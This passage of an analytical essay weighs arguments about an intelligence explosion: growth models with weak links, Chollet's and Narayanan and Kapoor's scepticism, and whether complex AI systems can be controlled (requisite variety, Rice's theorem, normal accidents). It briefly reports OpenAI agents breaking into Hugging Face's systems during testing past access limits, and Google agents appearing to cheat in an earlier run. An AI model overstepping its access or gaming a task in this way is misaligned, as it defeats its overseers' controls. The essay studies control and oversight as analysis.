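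Two versions of the simulation assume different rates of automation. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, so x is 1.7 per cent and Φ is just under 1. Growth rises only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Φ is then about 2, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

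Small changes would push the first version across the threshold for an explosion. In the formula, an automation rate of 1.8 per cent or an elasticity of 0.5 would be enough, with everything else unchanged. But just above the threshold, an explosion takes generations to become visible, so crossing it would hardly affect anyone alive. In the private-business version, Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually do all tasks, almost all or all but 3 per cent. The three paths look the same for about 75 years and then diverge sharply. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks but could never do the other 5 per cent, output would rise about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, and growth would then slow to the pace at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

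Critics object mainly to the assumed speed of automation. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), cites 13 per cent growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario but expects at least 30 per cent, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Historical rates of automation are a sensible starting point, but they may be a poor guide to systems that can learn a new job without anyone redesigning them, because they describe machines that people designed for one task at a time.

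A more important assumption for the intelligence explosion is that research uses the same mix of goods and services as everything else. AI in this model therefore cannot automate research any faster than it automates the rest of the economy. The simulation cannot represent a laboratory that automates all its programming while kindergartens and building sites carry on as before. Jones and Tonetti have a strong argument that output will accelerate slowly if automation spreads evenly, but their argument applies much less if AI companies automate themselves first.

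### The missing footprint

If an economic singularity were near, its effects should already be visible in the statistics. The Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), which considers the hypothesis that growth will rise sharply once information technology crosses some boundary. His key question is whether information can substitute for conventional inputs. He concluded that the singularity "is not near". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six tests and interprets his conclusion as meaning not before 2100.

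| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | it was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | it was rising, but would take about a century |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | outside computing, prices were falling slowly |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | it was slowly falling |
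| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | its share was rising, but would take more than a century |
| Wage growth speeds up, as each worker has more capital | it was slowing |

Only two of the six indicators were moving in the right direction, both slowly. Newer figures do not change this finding much. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in private business at 35 per cent in 1950, 33 per cent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 per cent in 2023. At its pace since 2000, it would reach 100 per cent around 2170.

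However, this test can fail in the same model. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over more tasks, but falls when they get better and cheaper at the tasks they already do. In one version of the computer-industry simulation, the two effects cancel and capital's share stays at about 37 per cent while growth explodes, so a government waiting for the share to rise would get no warning.

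Nordhaus's tests are reasonable evidence that no economic explosion was under way when he wrote, but much weaker evidence about how soon one would start, because an AI company could improve its models a great deal before this affected national productivity or wages. The figures that Chan and colleagues want companies to report would be more useful for oversight.

### How weak loops add up

Some economists who use much the same models think explosive growth is possible. Aghion, Jones and Jones accept this themselves. Jones and Tonetti describe the three economists' paper as showing that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In a 2023 talk for Markus' Academy, Charles Jones added that AI might lift growth above 2 per cent even if it automated only some tasks, because people could then concentrate on new ideas.

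Full automation has such a large effect because machines can make more machines, whereas the number of workers grows slowly. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest a fifth of output, that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year and that the capital stock is worth two and a half years of output. An economy run entirely by machines would then grow at 3 per cent a year (0.2/2.5 − 0.05). If the machines became twice as productive, it would grow at 11 per cent, and if they doubled again, at 27 per cent. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed research on full automation, find it a robust result that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would add to the effect but might not produce it alone.

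Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study partial automation across several sectors, where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. They identify technological feedback between research fields, as when better chips allow better software, and economic feedback, in which higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

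The loops together can therefore produce accelerating growth even if each alone would not. Suppose a lasting doubling of research effort eventually makes software 32 per cent more efficient and each chip 32 per cent faster, and the extra output pays for 23 per cent more chips. Each gain alone falls far short of doubling the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, but the gains multiply, and 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.23 is about 2.14. The first doubling of research thus leads to slightly more than a second doubling, so the process speeds up. Without the extra chips, the product would be only 1.74 and the process would slow down.

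In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5 per cent of work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is essentially about that condition. If σ is below 1 and some necessary task never gets easier, the gains eventually stop, however many feedback loops there are. If machines keep removing the weak links, the loops can continue, and the outcome depends on how quickly the links are removed.

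The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are probably also the slowest. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each could do so by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are judgements that draw on mathematical work by two of the same economists, so they don't provide independent support. If they are right, an explosion that depended on making more chips would be more likely to keep going, but it would also give governments more warning, because companies would have to build factories.

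### Fast capability and slow output

Output could grow extremely fast without an explosion in AI capability, for example if competent robots built more robots but never designed a better mind. AI capability could also explode while output grew much as before. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create land or natural resources, and that organisations and political systems take time to adjust. Cunningham and colleagues add a version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, in which AI improves mainly at AI research.

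Economists' forecasts are mostly about output, but they are easy to misread as forecasts about safety. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that weak links might delay explosive growth by 75 years, which may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and AI's existential risks. That is plausible for inequality, since incomes and jobs change along with the economy. It is much less convincing for existential risk, because a system can become dangerous long before it can do weak-link tasks such as running a kindergarten.

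Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI, because nearly every task has to improve before output can rise much. But they may bring the risks sooner, because damaging a single link can be enough to cause harm. A person with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory when growth might still be close to 2 per cent a year.

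Jones therefore wants people to use the intervening years to prepare, and his slides include a rough estimate of what preparation is worth. US policy analysts commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that measure, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of output per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending around 5 per cent of GDP a year, even without counting future generations. Jones acknowledges that the calculation is incomplete because it assumes the spending works. He thinks a much smaller sum, about $100 billion a year or a third of 1 per cent of US GDP, is easy to justify. He also suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety work, because AI companies do not bear the full cost of the risks they impose on others.

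## The AI researchers' case against runaway self-improvement

Economists such as Jones accept that AI may improve very quickly but doubt that the rest of the economy can keep up. The French AI researcher François Chollet, who created a popular programming tool for building neural networks, doubted that AI could improve that quickly. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues from a view of what intelligence is rather than from a growth model.

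### Brains in jars

Chollet held that intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and pointed out that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. He argued that improving the brain alone would therefore soon stop helping, much as a faster conveyor belt doesn't speed up a whole factory. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist.

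Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), MIRI being the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost none of those worlds contain any pattern to learn. Ours does, and in a world with patterns one method can be more general than another. Yudkowsky's example is a series of coin flips. One predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Another follows a rule named after the mathematician Laplace, and after M heads and N tails it gives heads a probability of:

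(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at about two-thirds. Within a couple of hundred flips, the rule does nearly as well as the first predictor on a coin with a 73 per cent bias, and far better on most other coins. A person is more general still, and can notice a repeating sequence of "heads, tails, tails", where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson likewise thought the theorem too trivial to set any useful limit on AI.

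They are right about the theorem. Chollet's separate point about bodies and upbringing is partly correct, because any new mind needs some experience before it can act well. Yudkowsky accepts this but sees no reason why an AI should need three decades of experience rather than three days.

Chollet also argued that if problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains share essentially one design, so we can learn little from their differences about what other designs could do. For example, the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee would not have shown that humans could never walk on the Moon.

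His favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had learned about it. Chollet had said that only civilisation as a whole could create a superhuman AI, and that such an AI, like a single person, could not build something smarter than itself. AlphaGo Zero shows that one system can surpass a whole culture's knowledge when practice takes few resources and the rules determine who has won. AI research is a harder case, because experiments use expensive chips and the results can be ambiguous.

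Yudkowsky also cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. He concluded that human brains combine badly because speech carries so little information between them. The same problem could limit the labour explosion, since a million copies of one model may also combine badly unless they communicate much better than people do.

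### Is progress linear?

Chollet's other main argument was that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Better robots build better robots, and larger empires can conquer more territory, but eventually another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or opponents push back. He thought science was the closest thing to a self-improving AI, and that its progress was "measurably linear" even though the effort put into it had grown exponentially. Physics, for example, made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.

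"Measurably" is too strong, because physics has no agreed unit of progress, and neither did Kurzweil's account of technology. But the general pattern resembles what Bloom and colleagues found in industries where output can be measured. Yudkowsky objected that world GDP has grown exponentially, which refutes Chollet's claim that no complex real system grows in proportion to its own size. GDP growth doesn't much help the case for an explosion, though, because economists cite the steadiness of exponential growth as evidence against one. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear and blamed bureaucracy, but gave little argument for this.

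Yudkowsky's better reply to Chollet was a thought experiment in which AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers. He guessed that AI might then progress 50 times as fast. Bottlenecks would remove most of the gain, but the rest would still be enormous. Chollet had written that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", which implies almost no gain.

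METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has since looked for such a gain inside a company. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports METR's finding that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some critics complained that Anthropic had removed too much data from the public report for anyone to check it. Others said the company's spending on compute had grown even faster than its models' abilities. If the second group is right, Chollet was wrong that progress is linear, but he may still be right that each step takes ever more resources.

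Chollet's 2017 description of AI systems as "hyper specialized" has dated more clearly, since models now write programs, translate and prove theorems. He designed ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, to test whether a system could solve unfamiliar problems. In a 2025 comment collected by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that failing it showed "a near-total inability to adapt", while passing showed only that the ability was above zero. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since verified a score of 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games without instructions, which people can solve completely. The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports a score of 62.7 per cent on its standard setup.

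In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson quoted Chollet as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and that it could not do any job from 2022 from beginning to end, not even a translator's. The claim about jobs still seems to hold, but the one about supervision is less secure, given how long agents can now work on research tasks. Neither claim settles whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because the feedback loop requires AI to do AI research, not a translator's job.

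### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves offered a different reason to expect slow progress. Their article *The Singularity Isn't Near* was a reply to Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by 2045. In its central passage, which the economist Arnold Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need increasingly specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They thought the brain was an extreme case, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer is made of billions of identical transistors. Vinge had worried that complexity would stop engineers from designing better chips, but Allen and Greaves applied the idea to the science of the mind.

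AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. That software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require brain science to speed up enormously, which the complexity brake makes unlikely. *Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that a singularity on Kurzweil's timeline would "absolutely require" rapid progress in understanding every facet of the brain.

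Cannon (2011) replied the same year, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He had brain scanning in mind, whereas developers trained artificial networks on huge amounts of data, but his principle was correct. AI has advanced rapidly even though neuroscientists are still far from understanding every facet of the brain. Allen and Greaves's forecast for 2045 can't be tested yet, but their reason for it has largely failed, because the lack of a theory of the mind has held AI back much less than they expected.

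Predicting or correcting a trained network's mistakes still takes some knowledge of how it reaches its answers, so the brake still applies to that work. Training may therefore have moved the problem of complexity from building AI to overseeing it.

More intelligent systems may also be much harder to design, whether or not anyone understands them. The technologist Ramez Naam gives a numerical example in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Suppose a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, and the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. The AI can then make a successor only √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 41 per cent. Each later multiplier is the square root of the one before, so the next gain is about 19 per cent. All the later gains together only double the first AI's intelligence.

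Naam concluded that there would be no takeoff unless difficulty rose linearly or very nearly so. His calculation can be repeated for other powers:

| Difficulty rises with intelligence to the power | Next three gains | All later gains together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100%, 100% | no limit |
| 1.1 | 88%, 77%, 68% | about 1,000 times |
| 1.5 | 59%, 36%, 23% | 4 times |
| 2 | 41%, 19%, 9% | 2 times |

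With an exponent of 1.1, self-improvement stops only after a thousandfold rise. Naam's conclusion therefore depends on an exponent that nobody has measured. His model also leaves out the growing number of copies that drives a labour explosion.

### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to language models in particular, not to training. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a mind needs an internal model of the world to predict the effects of its actions.

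He has also argued that a model which writes one word at a time will accumulate errors. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error that ruins the answer, a 100-step answer avoids such errors 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-step answer almost never does. This assumes that the model cannot notice a mistake and go back to correct it. Current models often can, and the growing length of the research tasks they complete is very hard to reconcile with his argument. The argument about the physical world is still open, but it matters less for an intelligence explosion that begins in software, since AI research is mostly done on computers.

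The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well on material that resembles their training data and fail unpredictably on anything else. He wants developers to combine them with explicit rules and logic. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reports that in September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence. The results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the strongest version of his view, because the benchmark's games are meant to be unfamiliar. But the most capable systems also run programs and use proof checkers, roughly the kind of tools he asked for, so their success partly supports his view.

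An intelligence explosion could happen even if LeCun and Marcus are both right. A language model that can never match a human mind might still help researchers find the design that replaces it. LeCun's and Marcus's objections are better reasons to expect a delay than to expect that AI will never reach runaway self-improvement.

### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They don't expect AI's capabilities to stop improving, but they oppose thinking of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species, and they consider superintelligence, as people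 usually conceive of it, an incoherent idea.

They argue that a long chain of events separates a better model from its effects on society. Narayanan set out four stages in a keynote to a machine-learning conference, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), using software engineering as his example:

- Methods: researchers produce more capable models, which is happening quickly.
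- Applications: companies turn the models into products, such as agents that write code.
- Early adoption: programmers learn to use the products well, after a period of casual experiment.
- Adaptation: organisations, professions and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan expects this to take decades, and says it has not really started even in software.

Each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* list several: the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably, the time people need to learn, safety requirements, and the slow pace of change in organisations, laws and norms. Safety matters most in fields such as medicine, where a mistake can kill someone. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the central steam engine with an electric generator. They took 40 years to work out that they could send power wherever they needed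 it and rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

Some limits are easier to remove. In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once OpenAI began choosing the model for users automatically. A company can quickly remove that kind of obstacle, but it cannot quickly remove one like medical licensing.

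Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and factories but, like the economists' argument, weaker for AI companies that automate their own research first, because they have no customers to persuade and few rules to satisfy. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects do not show continuity with past technologies, since effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point. They admit in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan says in the keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" something like that happens. Their theory is therefore mostly about how AI would affect society,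 and is much less informative about whether recursive self-improvement will happen.

Narayanan took up that question in September 2026, when Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI research its model Claude was leading. He warned against treating the delegation of tasks as faster progress, let alone an explosion. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He also thinks that researchers who consult similar models will come to have similar ideas, so each could become more productive while the field slowed down.

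He thinks AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people do the essential but hard-to-define work in between. A Google demonstration shows how much effort that work can involve. In May 2026 the company announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had added safeguards after agents seemed to cheat in an earlier run. They still counted the result as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task. The software precedent is useful but may not last, because AI companies are trying hard to automate the work still left to people.

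Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that skilled people already perform close to the best possible level at both tasks. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors don't necessarily act against their own interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction as worded, but it makes the reasoning behind it look much weaker. The forecasting prediction remains open. To refute it, AI would have to beat well-equipped teams of expert forecasters, not just average forecasters.

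### Control without matching intelligence

Vinge assumed that people could not confine a mind far more intelligent than their own. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that control depends on how much power a system has, which people can limit without matching its intelligence. The methods in *AI as Normal Technology* include audits, monitoring, fail-safes, automatic cut-offs, mathematical proofs that software meets its specification, and least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its job requires.

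Suppose an AI manages a company's payments, and the bank refuses any transfer above $10,000 unless two employees sign for it. The limit works however intelligent the AI is, as long as it cannot break into the bank's computers or deceive the employees. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that people can control AI in such ways without first aligning it, or giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

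Intelligence matters again in the proviso, because a more intelligent system is better at breaking in and deceiving. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems got past similar limits. The incident suggests that control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, though it doesn't show that control is impossible, because stronger isolation might have held the agents. It also happened during testing, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it.

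Misuse raises a similar difficulty. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that AI's effects, both good and bad, would take decades. But in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. For misuse, they argue separately that society can spread its defences widely enough to keep ahead of attackers. They prefer this to restricting the release of powerful models because they expect rivals to match any new capability within months.

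Narayanan's argument about AI research depends on people remaining in the process. He argues that they need not check every task, as long as they have enough points at which to intervene and keep investing in understanding the systems. He thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could destroy this balance, and that regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power. The OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional also wants laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, but worries that fear of self-improvement will lead to much broader bans.

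Narayanan's arguments for slow progress and for human control both depend on people doing the work they cannot yet specify well enough to hand over to AI. If AI learned to do that work, people would no longer be a bottleneck and would lose their main opportunities to intervene.

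## The case that more complex systems cannot be controlled

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit what a system does without matching its intelligence. Other writers reply that such limits will fail as complexity grows. Their arguments come from control theory, mathematical logic, the sociology of accidents and recent work on automated research, and they don't all mean the same thing by complexity. A model can be complex inside, like a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Its behaviour can be complex when it does many different things in different circumstances. The organisation around it can be complex when many people and programs depend on one another.

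The complexity of a system's structure doesn't determine the complexity of its behaviour. A vast network that only sorts photographs into cats and dogs has simple behaviour. Conversely, a system with very few rules can behave in ways that are hard to predict. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, with only six internal states and therefore about a dozen rules. It takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps to stop. The rules take a minute to read, but reading them doesn't reveal how long the machine will run.

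### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he described control as a game. A source of disturbances moves first, a regulator responds to that move, and a table lists the outcome of each pair of moves. The regulator tries to keep the outcome the same whatever the disturbance, as a thermostat keeps a bath at one temperature when someone adds cold water or opens a window.

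Ashby assumed that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Suppose there are 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so at most 10 disturbances can end in the same outcome. At least 100 different outcomes remain, however cleverly the regulator plays. With 20 responses the minimum falls to 50, and the regulator needs 1,000 responses to keep the outcome completely fixed. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of outcomes (O), disturbances (D) or responses (R), the rule is:

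V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It seems to make an advanced AI system hard to control, because the system can act in countless ways while its overseers can do little more than approve, reject or correct what it does, or switch it off. Ashby stressed that a regulator of fixed capacity cannot overcome the limit by reorganising itself. An economist who can't manage everything in an economy, for example, has to choose what to neglect.

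Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is only "a limited tautology" and that treating it as an empirical truth can make designers overlook good options. Ashby had already granted part of this, writing that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it only describes how someone can arrange entries in a table. The law limits a real overseer only if the overseer's situation resembles the table, particularly in that each disturbance needs its own response.

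One of Ashby's exercises shows how that assumption can fail. A butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough for three guests. More generally, if each response brings k disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of k. With 1,000 disturbances, 10 responses and k = 50, the minimum falls from 100 to 2.

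*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, calls this effect buffering and subtracts it from the right-hand side of the formula. Ashby's example was the tortoise, whose shell makes nearly all bites and blows equally harmless, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust separately.

An off switch works like the shell. It brings a machine to the same state whatever the machine was doing, so one response handles any number of disturbances, provided that the switch works and someone uses it in time. The bank's $10,000 limit in the previous section's example is similar, since one rule can stop an AI from making any large payment. But ensuring that the AI spends each smaller sum wisely requires judging every purchase. The law is therefore a greater obstacle to directing an AI in detail than to preventing a few specific disasters.

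Ashby also argued that "largeness in itself is not the source" of the difficulty in controlling large systems. The difficulty usually comes from the variety of disturbances, which may be smaller than it looks. Twenty switches allow about a million combinations, but if one lever moves them all together, only two occur. Ashby called such a regularity a constraint, and thought that a regulator that could not increase its capacity or accept lower standards could succeed only by finding one. Engineers rely on constraints when they design a bridge from girders without considering every atom. Research into the inner workings of AI models is partly a search for similar regularities.

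### Must an overseer model the system?

A later claim by Ashby seems to require much more of overseers. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) tries to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. If this applied to AI, people would need something like a working copy of a system, in their heads or their tools, to control it well.

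The theorem proves less than its title suggests. *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, explains that Conant and Ashby showed only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness behaves as if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose its response, though it need not actually do so internally. A commenter on the post complains that people have cited Conant and Ashby's paper more than 1,300 times, including in sweeping claims about superintelligence, although the mathematician John Baez has questioned whether it proves what it sets out to prove.

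The post then gives a condition under which an optimal regulator of minimal size must build a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model. This result is interesting for the theory of minds but requires little more of an overseer.

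The claim also concerns the best possible regulator, and an overseer may need much less. A thermostat can keep a room within two degrees of its target without a model of the weather. An AI company needs an accurate account of a system's network connections to keep it off the internet, but not of everything the system thinks. The company needs to know much more about the system's reasoning if it wants to rely on the system's advice.

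### No program can check every program

Another argument is that nobody could establish that an advanced AI is safe, even with unlimited time. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction.

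Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI. They supposed that someone has a perfect checker, which can take any program and input and determine whether running them will harm people. Their proof that it cannot exist has four steps:

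1. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
2. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. If T runs forever, the harmful step never comes.
3. Give the new program to the checker. Its verdict on harm also reveals whether T stops.
4. Since T and I could be any program and input, the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. So there can be no such checker.

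Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Predicting whether the machine will do harm would then include predicting what every possible program does.

The proof is correct, but its definition of containment is very demanding, because the checker must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a checker that refuses everything, which would never let a harmful program through. It also does not rule out a more useful checker that accepts only programs with a proof of safety, though this checker would refuse many harmless programs too. Engineers often accept that kind of error, for instance when they reject a bridge design that might have stood.

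In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argues that engineers need to understand only the programs they actually run, and can write those so that they are easier to verify. Researchers have proved, for example, that an operating system correctly implements its specification. CSER compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every statement. It adds that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

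Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that proofs of correctness work only for narrow classes of program, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors and could not be so limited. This conflates what a system can learn with what it can do. An AI might receive detailed data about an epidemic and still have to stop after an hour and return only a written report. People could then misuse or misunderstand the report, but that is a different problem from deciding what every program does.

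Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues softened their conclusion before publication. In an earlier version (2016), they called containment impossible in principle. In the published version, they say this only of "total containment" and add that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. An error rate of one in a billion could be acceptable for most purposes, but not for a system that makes a billion dangerous decisions a day.

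They also use the "busy beaver" puzzle to argue that checking is hard in practice. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of states. In 2021 the five-state case was still open because mathematicians could not tell whether about 40 machines ever stopped. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Whether a machine stops remains undecidable in general, so the result supports CSER's distinction between all programs and particular ones. But the proof came more than sixty years after the puzzle's invention and concerned machines with about ten rules each, so it offers little encouragement for proving things about a large neural network.

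Undecidability isn't really the obstacle for today's language models. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it always stops if a company caps the number of tokens. In principle, someone could then test it on every input of a given length. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens, and nobody has defined harm precisely enough for a program to check. CSER accepts that complex programs can have consequences that people cannot predict in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk. Better methods could reduce this risk because it comes from practical limits, not from a theorem.

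### Normal accidents

Proofs about programs also leave out the people and equipment around them. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. A reading from another instrument led them to believe that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Each failure was fairly small, but nobody had planned for the combination.

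The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on such cases in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which classifies systems by two features. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to stop. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a cancelled lecture rarely disrupts anything else. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can follow how its parts interact. Nuclear plants have both features, so Perrow expected small failures in them occasionally to combine and spread before anyone understood what was happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even though they may be rare.

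Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow strict procedures immediately, and an organisation can't easily have both. Extra safety devices may not help either, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Among n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs. For a group of AI agents that can all communicate, the figures are:

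| Agents | Possible pairs | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | about 167 billion |

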